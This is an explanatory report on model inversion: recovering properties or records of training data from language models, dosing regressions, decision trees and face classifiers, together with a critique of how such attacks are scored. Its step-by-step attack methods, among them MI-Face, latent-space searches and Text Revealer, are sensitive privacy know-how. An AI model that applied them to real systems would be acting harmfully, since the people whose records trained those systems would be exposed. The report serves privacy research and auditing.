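# Model inversion in language models: recovering properties of the training data

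## What model inversion is and what a model can give away

Model inversion means using a trained machine-learning model to recover information about its training data. The person attempting it has the model, or can at least send it queries, but not the data. Sometimes the aim is to recover a single record, such as a patient's letter or a photograph of a face. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, inversion more often recovers a fact about the data as a whole, such as its subject, its vocabulary or the share of records that concern women.

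Suppose a hospital has 10,000 written dialogues between patients and doctors. It downloads a general-purpose language model, trains it further on the dialogues and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. The dialogues never leave the hospital's computers. The chatbot is the *target model*, the one whose training data someone wants to learn about. How much could a stranger find out about the dialogues from it?

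### How a model absorbs its data

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "I have had this cough for three", it might assign 0.5 to "weeks", 0.3 to "days" and almost 0 to "tables". To produce a reply, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

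Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the tokens that really came next in the training text become more probable. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability of each true token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_0, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

A true token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. One with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and one with probability 1 adds nothing.

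Pretraining is the long first round of this training, on a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on data for a particular job, here the hospital's dialogues. The hospital can fine-tune in two ways, which *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) treats as separate cases. The hospital can count the loss on the doctors' replies only, which teaches the model to answer patients. Or it can count the loss on whole dialogues, which also teaches the model to write like a patient and so gives it more chances to learn what patients reveal about themselves.

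Either way, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like the hospital's. If unusually many of the hospital's patients have diabetes, the chatbot will be more likely to use the word "insulin" than the downloaded model was. An attacker's evidence about the training data comes from shifts like this.

Much of the older research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose the hospital also trains a classifier that labels each incoming message "cardiology", "maternity" or "psychiatry". For each message, it computes a probability for every label, called its *confidence* in that label. The loss is calculated as before, with the correct label in place of the true next token.

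### Three levels of access

A visitor to the hospital's website has black-box access, which means they can only send messages and read the replies. Black-box interfaces differ in how much they expose. One chatbot returns only text, while another also returns the probabilities of the tokens it chose from. A classifier may return its confidence in every label or only the winning label. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that probabilities give an attacker more information, and that the number of queries becomes critical when the attacker sees only labels.

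An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights. If the hospital ships its chatbot as an app that runs the model on patients' phones, anyone who can take the app apart has this access. They can compute the loss on any text, inspect the model's internal activations, and compare its weights with those of the model the hospital originally downloaded.

Grey-box access is anything in between. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security), Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) say it could mean knowing the model's architecture, some training settings or the public model it started from. Huang and colleagues' definition requires more. Their grey-box attacker can query the model, knows the fine-tuning procedure and the number of records, and has *auxiliary data*, meaning data that resembles the private set.

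A contractor who built one hospital's chatbot might now work for a second hospital that has its own dialogues. The contractor can use those dialogues to fine-tune *shadow models* on sets with a known make-up, such as 30% women in one and 50% in another, and learn how the share of women affects a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues assume that the auxiliary data differ from the private data only in the share the attacker wants to estimate. This assumption favours the attacker, because a real second hospital would also differ in its specialties, its region and the way its doctors write.

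### Five questions about the data

In membership inference, someone who already has one patient's dialogue tries to find out whether it was among the 10,000 used for training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes one of the simplest methods, which is to compute the model's loss on the record and guess "yes" if the loss is below the average for training examples. Even a yes-or-no answer can harm the patient. If a model's training data came only from patients with an infectious disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

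In record reconstruction, the attacker does not have the dialogue and tries to recover its text, word for word or nearly so. In attribute inference, a milder variant, the attacker has most of a record and infers a missing field, such as HIV status. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, classifies attribute inference as "partial inversion".

Class inversion tries to recover what a typical member of a class looks like, and it requires a classifier. For example, if a hospital uses a classifier to sort patient messages, the attacker searches for a message that it labels "psychiatry" with the highest possible confidence. The result may not match any message a patient ever wrote, because the search selects whatever raises the classifier's confidence.

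*What share of the records has some property?* This is property inference. Let $P(x)$ be 1 if dialogue $x$ has the property and 0 if it does not. The *property ratio* over $n$ dialogues is then

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i)$$

If 3,000 of the 10,000 dialogues come from women, $r$ is 0.3. No dialogue contains that number, and an attacker can estimate it without recovering any of them.

*What prompt produced this output?* The hospital probably places a hidden instruction before every conversation, perhaps telling the chatbot never to quote waiting times. Prompt inversion tries to recover that instruction from the chatbot's replies or its next-token probabilities. The model receives the instruction in use rather than in training, so recovering it reveals nothing about the 10,000 dialogues.

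A defence against one of these attacks may not stop another. Salem and colleagues studied five risks, including membership inference, property inference and reconstruction. For every ordered pair, they proved either that security against the first implies security against the second or that in general it does not. This matters for the hospital because, as Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) stress in *QuanText*, differential privacy, the standard guarantee for single records, gives only weak protection to proportions.

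### What the term covers

Researchers disagree about which of these attacks to call "model inversion". NIST uses the term only for class inversion, which produces something similar in meaning to the training data but "cannot directly reconstruct" it. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy-enhancing technologies, instead treats model inversion and data reconstruction as the same attack. Wang and Luan say inversion can target single samples, classes or whole distributions, but they list membership inference and the extraction of training text separately.

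*Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024, since revised), divides the field by technique. It uses "inversion attack" to mean reconstructing an input from an observed signal, such as a list of probabilities or a reply. This includes prompt inversion but excludes sampling a model until it emits memorised training text, which the survey treats as an adjacent problem. The distinction is sensible as a way to classify methods, but it fits poorly with the survey's own formal definition, which concerns training data and the sensitive characteristics that a model represents, since a hidden prompt is hardly either.

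This report defines "model inversion" broadly as using a model's outputs, weights or internal signals to infer what its inputs or training data were like. The information recovered matters more than the technique for understanding what a model gives away. Narrower terms identify specific kinds of inversion.

### Who wants to know, and who would rather they did not

Privacy research has mostly focused on individuals, but an organization may also want to hide a proportion that identifies nobody. Huang and colleagues give the examples of a hospital with many HIV patients, which might fear stigma if that became known, and a company whose customer-service chats show that it serves mainly people on low incomes. They also observe that such facts often have little to do with the model's job. A chatbot can answer billing questions without any information about customers' average income, so in principle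 a firm could hide that income and still have a chatbot that answers the questions.

AI developers guard facts about their data too. When California passed a law requiring them to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling its datasets trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A district court refused to suspend it, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The public needs more openness about how companies build these systems, according to the brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for similar summaries in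 the EU.

Readers of a published summary have to trust the publisher, and outside auditors rarely get to check the summary against the data. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. They argue for white-box access and for outside-the-box access, which includes documentation and data. Even an auditor with white-box access to the weights typically does not see the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, and so has to infer its properties from the model, as an attacker does. An auditor checking whether the hospital's dialogues include enough elderly patients for the chatbot's advice to be safe would use the same property inference as an attacker trying to learn about its HIV caseload.

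### The no-target baseline

Suppose a stranger studies the chatbot and correctly reports that about 64% of the hospital's patients are women. Did that figure come from the chatbot?

ChatDoctor is a collection of online exchanges between patients and doctors. In the part that Huang and colleagues could label by sex, 19,206 of 29,791 patients were female, or 64.5%. They also had Llama-1, an open model released before ChatDoctor existed, generate patient messages without fine-tuning, and 64.2% of the patients in those messages were female. An attacker who extracted "64%" from a model fine-tuned on ChatDoctor would therefore have an accurate answer, but it would not be evidence of a leak, because the model could have given much the same answer before fine-tuning.

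What an attacker could have guessed from public data or a public base model, without touching the target, is the *no-target baseline*. An attack has taken something from the target only to the extent that it does better. Salem and colleagues express this as the attacker's advantage. If an attack succeeds with probability $s$, and an attacker with the same prior knowledge but no access to the model succeeds with probability $G$, then

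$$\text{advantage} = \frac{s - G}{1 - G}$$

Suppose 65% of the hospital's patients are women and the attacker wants to guess the sex of the patient in one dialogue. Answering "woman" every time is right 65% of the time, so an attack that is right 72% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2. Wang and colleagues, who study the release of text datasets, instead use a ratio, the factor by which a release could multiply the chance of guessing a secret proportion, for any attacker and any prior knowledge.

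Published attacks have done worse than the baseline before. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attribute inference with imputation, which fills in a missing field from patterns in similar data without using a target model. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value beat three of the four attacks they ran. They then varied how much similar data the attacker had. The attacker tried to identify Hispanic patients in a set of Texas hospital records and was scored on the share of its 100 most confident picks that were correct.

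| Method | 5,000 similar records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no target model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An attacker who already had 5,000 similar records gained nothing measurable from the model, but for one who had only 50, white-box access doubled the score. The baseline therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a result means little unless we know what data the attacker started with. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that most of what the model supplied was knowledge of the population its records came from, which worked equally well against patients who were never in the training set. This harms an individual patient in a different way from exposing their own record, but it directly reveals the patient profile that a hospital may want to keep confidential.

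An obvious way to measure the baseline for a fine-tuned language model is to run the same attack on the public model it started from. Huang and colleagues did this when they estimated how common certain diagnoses were in the data. For sex, they instead fine-tuned separate target models on sets with 30%, 50% and 70% women, so that no single prior guess could be right about all three.

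## Inverting drug-dose models and face classifiers

The term "model inversion" comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which took a formula for recommending doses of the blood thinner warfarin and used it in reverse to infer a patient's genes from their dose. A year later, some of the same researchers reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system. These results started a dispute over whether an attacker who learns something true about a person has learned it from that person's data. The work on faces later raised the more basic problem of how to tell whether a reconstruction is correct.

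### From a dose to a gene

Warfarin prevents strokes, but it is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose depends partly on a gene called VKORC1, for which a patient has one of three combinations of variants: G/G, A/G or A/A.

An international consortium collected patients' records from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression to them. The regression predicts a dose by multiplying each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Fredrikson and colleagues rebuilt the model from 2,644 of these patients and held back another 853 for comparison. The consortium's records are public, with identifying details removed, so they stood in for data a hospital would keep private.

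The attacker wants to know one patient's VKORC1 type. They can query the model, and they know the patient's stable dose, age, race, height and weight, and possibly other background. They also know how common each value of each attribute is in the dataset (its marginal frequency) and how large the model's errors tend to be, both of which medical studies often publish.

The attack tries each genotype in turn. The attacker writes it into the patient's record, runs the completed record through the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one. If $y$ is the real dose and $f(x')$ is the model's prediction for a candidate record $x'$, the score of genotype $t$ is

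$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x'} \pi\big(y, f(x')\big) \prod_i p_i(x'_i)$$

The sum runs over every candidate record that has genotype $t$ and agrees with what the attacker knows. The term $\pi(y, f(x'))$ is the probability that the true dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(x')$, and $p_i(x'_i)$ is the marginal frequency of the candidate's value for attribute $i$. The attacker picks the genotype with the highest score.

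Suppose the three genotypes are equally common and the attacker knows everything else about the patient. The model predicts 40 mg a week for G/G, 30 mg for A/G and 20 mg for A/A, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. If the patient takes 21 mg a week, the scores are 9% for G/G, 37% for A/G and 54% for A/A. The attacker guesses A/A, and for patients like this one the guess will be wrong nearly half the time.

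Multiplying the frequencies treats a patient's attributes as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues defend this as the least biased assumption for someone who knows only the marginal frequencies, and they show that no other method makes fewer errors on average under this assumption. Jayaraman and Evans call it a very strong assumption, since real attributes are often correlated. For example, VKORC1 variants are much more common in some populations than in others.

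An attacker who always guessed the most common VKORC1 type would be right for 36% of patients, while one who used the model was right for up to 58%. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a separate regression on the records solely to predict the genotype, and it beat the attack by only about 5 percentage points. For a second gene, CYP2C9, always guessing the most common type was right for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the separate regression improved on that.

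I think 36% is too low a bar, though.

It is the score of an attacker who knows the patient's race and dose but ignores both. For someone who holds a comparable set of records, the purpose-built regression is a better estimate of what can be inferred without the dosing model. That person could fit the regression themselves and do slightly better than by inverting the dosing model. An attacker with no records could use the published formula in place of a study of thousands of patients. Jayaraman and Evans found much the same pattern in the Texas hospital records.

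Fredrikson and colleagues made one more comparison, between patients whose records had trained the model and patients whose records had not. The attack on VKORC1 was 3 points more accurate for the training patients in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 4. For CYP2C9 the difference was 1.5 points. These gaps are small, but they persisted on average when the researchers divided the data in 100 other ways. (Differentially private versions of the model could close the gap, but at a cost to patients in simulated trials.)

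### Patients who never gave their data

The attack would have worked almost as well on a patient who took warfarin but had refused to join the study, because it could still have used their dose to predict their VKORC1 type. This raises the question of whether the model would have breached that patient's privacy.

After the warfarin example, Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Privacy* (2016), recommend "Statistical inference considered harmful", a blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. According to *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques* (Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer, 2016), McSherry reserves the word "private" for "secrets that you can keep by withholding your data". Other facts about a person may be just as personal, but anyone can infer them from datasets that the person never joined. By this standard, most of the warfarin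 result counts as medical knowledge rather than a loss of privacy. Shmatikov's slides label what a model reveals about the whole population "science", and use "privacy breach" only for the difference between what it reveals about members of the training set and what it reveals about everyone else.

Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, turned this view into a definition. Two of the three had worked on the warfarin study. They measure an inversion attack by

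$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{training member}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{random person}]$$

They also considered measuring attacks against the no-target baseline, but decided against it because a model that had only learned a general trend would then count as leaky, and they thought the trend existed before the model.

How successful the warfarin attack appears depends on the measure. Its advantage over an attacker who guesses the most common genotype is $(0.58 - 0.36)/(1 - 0.36)$, or about 0.34, but its advantage is only about 0.03 on Yeom and colleagues' measure.

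Their mathematics also shows when a member gap appears. Take an attribute with two equally common values, and suppose that switching between them moves the model's prediction by $\tau$. The model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_S$ for training members and $\sigma_D$ for the population. Then

$$\text{Adv} = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_D}\right)$$

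where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve lies less than $z$ standard deviations above the average. The first term is the attacker's success rate on members, and the second is the success rate on the population. If the model fits members and strangers equally well, the two terms cancel. If it overfits, meaning that it predicts its own training records better than new ones, a gap can open. With $\tau = 2$ mg, $\sigma_S = 1$ mg and $\sigma_D = 2$ mg, the attacker is right about 84% of members and 69% of other people, an advantage of 0.15.

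If the attribute instead changes the dose by 20 mg, the attacker is right about practically everyone, and the advantage falls to almost nothing. An attack can therefore reveal the gene of every patient it targets and still have zero advantage, because it works equally well on people outside the training data.

Jayaraman and Evans object to leaving that harm out. Citing Graham Cormode, they argue that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it allows a more accurate guess about a person, even if that person's record was not in the training set. They would call the result "science" only if the attacker already knew the population well. Acs and colleagues, who broadly side with McSherry, concede that some inferences about groups do harm and want an ethics committee to review them. They also think the size of the group matters, because a statistic that is harmless when it describes a city may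 be harmful when it describes one building.

Acs and colleagues propose a practical test that deletes one person's record, regenerates the release and repeats the prediction about that person. If the prediction hardly changes, it was based on other people's data.

Neither this test nor the member gap does much to help an organization hide a fact about its dataset as a whole. The link between VKORC1 and dose holds for warfarin patients in general, so an attacker who finds it learns little about these 2,644 people. The share of them with type A/A would reveal something about this group, since another hospital's share could be much higher or lower. But deleting one patient changes that share by less than 0.04 percentage points, so a test for the effect of one record would miss the leak.

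### A survey with a larger gap

Membership mattered much more in a 2015 experiment. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked decision trees, which classify people by the answers to a series of questions about them. Users of the online service BigML had published the trees for others to download.

One tree was trained on 332 people's answers to a survey about how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. Another tree was trained on 16,127 people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Here the sensitive question was whether the respondent had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

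Anyone who downloaded a tree could see how many training respondents had followed each path through it. The attacker knew a target's other answers and worked out which paths were consistent with a "yes" to the sensitive question and which with a "no". The attacker then weighed the two answers using the counts for those paths. In the results below, precision is the share of "yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that the attacker found.

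| Method | Steak survey: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Social survey: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "no" | 82.9% | 0% | 0% | 82.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack without path counts | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Attack with path counts | 86.4% | 100% | 21.1% | 80.3% | 100% | 0.7% |

With the counts, the attacker never wrongly labeled anyone a cheater or a film watcher, but found only about a fifth of the people who had admitted to cheating and fewer than one in a hundred of the film watchers. On the social survey, always guessing "no" was more accurate overall than the attack. The attack therefore works poorly across respondents in general, but it can identify a few of them with certainty.

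To measure the member gap, the researchers trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data. They report that membership raised precision by up to 70% and recall by up to 20%. Their summary of the steak survey gives a 593-fold gain in precision and a 371-fold gain in recall, which are hard to believe. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so a 593-fold gain would put it below 0.2% for non-members, while picking people at random would achieve about 17%.

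Even the smaller figures far exceed the gap for warfarin, probably because of overfitting. A tree can keep splitting respondents until a path describes only a few of them, whereas the warfarin formula summarizes thousands of patients in a short list of weights. Respondents would have been much safer if they had stayed out of the steak survey, so this leak counts as a breach even by McSherry's standard.

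### From a name to a face

An attacker can try three genotypes one after another but can't try every possible photograph. The pictures in the 2015 face experiment had about 10,300 pixels, each with a brightness anywhere between 0 and 1. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart therefore replaced the exhaustive trial with a search called MI-Face. The attacker knows a person's name and has a face classifier that outputs a confidence score for each name on its list. MI-Face looks for an image that the classifier assigns to that person's name with high confidence.

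1. Start with a blank image $x_0$, in which every pixel is 0.
2. Compute the cost $c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x)$, where $f_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that image $x$ shows the named person. An optional extra term can bring in other evidence, such as a blurred photograph of the person.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla c$, which gives, for each pixel, how much the cost would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
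4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and clean up the result: $x_i = \text{Process}\big(x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla c(x_{i-1})\big)$, with a step size $\lambda$ of 0.1.
5. Repeat until the cost has stopped improving for 100 steps, has passed a set threshold, or the search has run for 5,000 steps. Return the image with the lowest cost.

The paper sets the threshold at 0.99. This presumably refers to confidence, because a cost of 0.99 would mean the classifier was only 1% confident.

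The researchers tested MI-Face on a database from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, which holds ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. They trained three networks on seven photographs of each person and held out the other three. The simplest, softmax regression, has no hidden layers and computes its confidence directly from weighted pixels. A multilayer perceptron adds one hidden layer of 3,000 units. A stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers, which learn to compress a face and restore it.

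Only the autoencoder needed the clean-up in step 4. For this model, the search changed the compressed version of the face instead of the pixels. At each step of the search, the software expanded the compressed version into a picture, removed noise, sharpened the picture and compressed it again.

The researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to test whether the reconstructed faces were recognizable. Each worker saw a reconstruction next to five photographs and either chose the matching person or answered that the person was absent. The target was among the five in 80% of the trials. For softmax regression, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall and identified the target up to 87% of the time when it was present. Random guessing among the six options would be right about 17% of the time. The other two networks produced fainter and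 blurrier faces, but workers did at least twice as well as chance.

The paper's most striking figure, close to 95% for "skilled" workers, deserves less weight. Workers counted as skilled if they completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right, so the researchers selected them partly for the accuracy they then reported. The line-up was also fairly easy, because the other faces were random picks from the database. Workers could identify the right person by a beard or a pair of glasses even if the reconstruction wasn't a good likeness.

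MI-Face works best when the attacker has the model's weights, because the gradient is then quick to compute. Recovering a face took an average of 1.4 seconds for softmax regression, about 11 minutes for the autoencoder and about 21 minutes for the perceptron. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing the pixels one at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. The researchers succeeded with this method on softmax regression, but estimated that recovering a single face from either of the other models would take 50 to 80 days.

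### When a class is one person

The network had not been trained on the photographs of the target used in the line-up, so the workers had recognised the person rather than a training photograph. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* explains why this was possible.

As this 2016 paper points out, every training image for a name shows the same person, so the search produces something like an average of that person's photographs. The average of seven photographs still shows the person's face.

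The same procedure reveals much less when a class is broad. The 2016 paper tried inversion on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in classes such as "airplane" and "truck". The resulting images matched no training photograph, and no human could recognise them. At best, as with "truck", they vaguely resembled an average of everything in the class. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that inversion describes a class, and describes the training data only where the training sample makes up the whole class.

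The objection that model inversion only infers facts about a population is weaker when a class contains one person. Nobody can work out a stranger's face from general knowledge about faces, and a name appears on a classifier's list only because somebody supplied photographs of that person. The people in the AT&T database could have kept their faces out of the model by withholding their pictures, whereas the warfarin patients could not have prevented inferences about their genes by withholding their data.

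In a hospital's message classifier, by contrast, the "psychiatry" class might combine messages from thousands of patients, so a message that scores highly would not expose any particular patient. It might still show which words are typical of the group.

### Searching only among faces

In the AT&T experiment, inversion produced the clearest faces from softmax regression, the least accurate of the three classifiers (7.5% error), and the blurriest from the autoencoder, the most accurate (3.3% error). This suggested that inversion might work less well on larger networks. *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) reports that inversion had by then worked mostly on shallow models, and that inverting deep networks usually produced unrecognisable images.

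A face classifier is trained to tell real faces apart, so its output for an image that isn't a face may be meaningless. Far more arrangements of 10,000 pixels look like noise than like people, and the classifier matches some of that noise to a name with high confidence. A search that can change any pixel can easily end up at one of these noise images instead of a face.

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 attack, GMI, deals with this by restricting the search. The attacker first collects public photographs of other people and trains an image generator on them. The generator is usually a generative adversarial network, in which one network turns a list of numbers into a picture and another is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. After training, almost any reasonable list of numbers produces a plausible face. The list is called a latent vector, and the set of all such lists is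 the latent space.

The attacker then searches the latent space instead of the pixels. They start with a latent vector $w$, generate the face $G(w)$, show it to the target classifier and use the gradient to adjust $w$. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general form of the search as

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \Big(-\log P_T\big(y \mid G(w)\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(w)\Big)$$

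$P_T(y \mid G(w))$ is the target classifier's confidence that the generated face belongs to person $y$. The second term penalises images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The logarithm helps at the start of a search, when confidence is close to zero. If confidence rises from 0.001 to 0.01, MI-Face's loss falls only from 0.999 to 0.99, while the logarithmic loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

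Later attacks refined the generator and the search. In 2021 Chen and colleagues introduced KEDMI, which trains a generator specifically for inversion. LOMMA, a later method, uses additional models in the search so that the image does not fit only the peculiarities of one network.

Generators made the reconstructed faces far more convincing but harder to interpret. MI-Face started from a blank image and used no photographs, so any resemblance to a face had to come from the classifier. With a generator, the skin, eyes and lighting come from public data, and an attacker could produce an equally realistic face of a stranger without any target model. Only the features that distinguish one person from another can be attributed to the target model, and the realism of the picture makes those features hard to judge by eye.

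### Faces that fool only the classifier

To score thousands of reconstructions, most researchers adopted a method that Zhang and colleagues had used in 2020. They train a second classifier, the evaluation model, on the same private photographs and list of names as the target model. If the evaluation model assigns a reconstruction to the right name, the attack counts as a success. Recent attacks scored above 90% on this test, and some scored close to 100%.

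Ho and colleagues argue that the test is unsound. A search that maximises a classifier's confidence can produce an image that the classifier labels as the person but that does not resemble them. Researchers in another field already called such images Type I adversarial examples, and knew that an image that fools one network often fools others with similar training. An evaluation model trained on the same data and task as the target is therefore likely to make the same mistakes.

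They checked this by collecting reconstructions that did not look like the intended person and giving them to evaluation models. For one attack, two evaluation models accepted 89% and 74% of these failures. For another attack, the figure was 98%. As a control, the researchers paired ordinary photographs of strangers with random names from the list. The same evaluation models accepted fewer than 1% of these pairs.

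Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation model with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts both images and text. They showed it a reconstruction and four real photographs of the target and asked whether all of them depicted the same individual. They then rescored 27 attack setups, including these:

| Attack | Target network | Public images for the generator | Success by evaluation model | Success by Gemini 2.0 |
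|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | ResNet18 | Faces from Flickr | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | ResNet18 | Faces from Flickr | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | ResNet18 | Faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | VGG16 | Faces from Flickr | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLGMI | VGG16 | Celebrity photographs | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA | VGG16 | Celebrity photographs | 90.1% | 79.9% |

No setup reached 80% by the new measure. In the first row, the evaluation model accepted 95% of the reconstructions that Gemini rated good and 90% of those it rated bad, so its acceptance barely distinguished good reconstructions from bad ones. The evaluation model could also rank targets in the wrong order. It rated the PPA attack as 12 points less successful against the MaxViT network than against ResNet18, while Gemini rated it as 2 points more successful.

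The choice of public images made a large difference. PLGMI did much better with a generator trained on celebrity photographs from the same collection as the private images than with one trained on faces from Flickr. IFGMI did far worse with faces from artworks, although it still scored 72.5% on the evaluation model. The target network was the same within each comparison, so the results reflect the attacker's own data as much as the network's leakage.

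When Ho and colleagues tested Gemini on real photographs, it recognised 94% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 4.4% of pairs that showed different people. The 4.4% is a rough no-target baseline, since it is how often Gemini would accept a stranger's face. The 1.6% for artworks is below it, so there was no sign that this attack recovered anyone. The 28% for PPA is well above it. ResNet18 did leak the appearance of some people in its training data, but of far fewer than the 91% that the standard test suggested.

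One of the 27 setups attacked a classifier that recognised dog breeds. Gemini judged that 75% of the reconstructions showed the right breed, a higher score than most of the attacks on human faces achieved. But a breed is a broad class, so a correct picture of a poodle reveals what the classifier learned about poodles in general without revealing anything about a particular dog in the training photographs.

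## Searching for text that a classifier labels with confidence

MI-Face could improve a picture gradually because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. A search over text cannot make such small changes, because no word lies halfway between "cough" and "fever". Trying every possible message is also infeasible. BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{89}$ different messages of 20 tokens.

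Attackers get around this by searching over something continuous that stands in for the words, and converting the result into words at the end.

### Making words continuous

The first layer of a text classifier replaces each token with an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. Those numbers can change by small amounts, so a search can optimise them directly to raise the classifier's confidence in a label, then pick the token with the nearest embedding. Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022) tried this in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models* and did about as well as random guessing. An optimised embedding can fall between those of real tokens, and the nearest real token may affect the classifier quite differently.

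They had more success with a weighted blend of real tokens. For each position $i$ in the text, the attacker keeps one adjustable score $z_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the classifier receives the weighted average of the embeddings $W_v$:

$$a_{i,v} = \frac{e^{z_{i,v}/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_{i,u}/T}}, \qquad e_i = \sum_v a_{i,v} W_v$$

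The classifier's own weights stay fixed. The search changes only the scores, to minimise the classifier's loss for a chosen label $y$:

$$\hat{Z} = \arg\min_Z \mathcal{L}\big(f(e_1, \ldots, e_n),\, y\big)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how close each blend is to a single token. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the blend at $T = 1$ is 73% the first token and 27% the second, while at $T = 0.1$ it is more than 99.99% the first. Parikh and colleagues started at 0.1 and lowered the temperature slightly at every step, so that each blend converged to one token that the attacker could read.

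A variant called Gumbel-softmax adds fresh random noise $g_{i,v}$ to every score before the softmax, and minimises the average loss over that noise:

$$a_{i,v} = \frac{e^{(z_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T}}{\sum_u e^{(z_{i,u}+g_{i,u})/T}}, \qquad \hat{Z} = \arg\min_Z \mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(e_1, \ldots, e_n),\, y\big)\big]$$

The noise is distributed so that the token with the highest noisy score is a random sample from the softmax of the original scores. At low temperatures, the search therefore tests inputs close to different real tokens each time, instead of settling early on a single blend of tokens.

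Neither method does anything to make the result readable. A third option is to let a text generator do the writing, much as the later face attacks searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce. The attacker adjusts the generator's hidden state, the internal numbers that summarise the text so far and determine which tokens are likely next. If $H_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $G$ is the generator and $p_a$ is the classifier's confidence in label $a$, the attacker looks for the change $\Delta H_t$ that solves

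$$\min_{\Delta H_t} \; -\log p_a\big(G(H_t + \Delta H_t)\big)$$

### How Text Revealer works

Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022), in *Text Revealer*, built the best-known attack of this kind. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind GMI.) The attacker has white-box access to a text classifier and knows roughly what sort of text its owner trained it on, such as restaurant reviews. The attack runs as follows:

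1. Collect public text of the same sort and extract the phrases that occur more than 20 times. These phrases are the templates. For reviews they include "one of the best" and "i will never go".
2. Fine-tune GPT-2, a small open text generator, on the public text.
3. Choose a label, such as "five stars", and give GPT-2 a template to continue.
4. As GPT-2 writes, run its text through the target classifier, compute the loss for the chosen label, and shift GPT-2's hidden state in the direction that lowers the loss.

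The hidden-state technique comes from PPLM, which steers a generator towards a topic or tone. Zhang and colleagues wanted to steer it towards private text instead, and their formal objective is to minimise the distance between the generated text and the private records with the chosen label. The attacker doesn't have those records, so the attack uses the classifier's loss in place of the distance. Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the loss is small when the input resembles the training data. But the loss for "five stars" is also small for almost any gushing review, even one unlike any in the training set.

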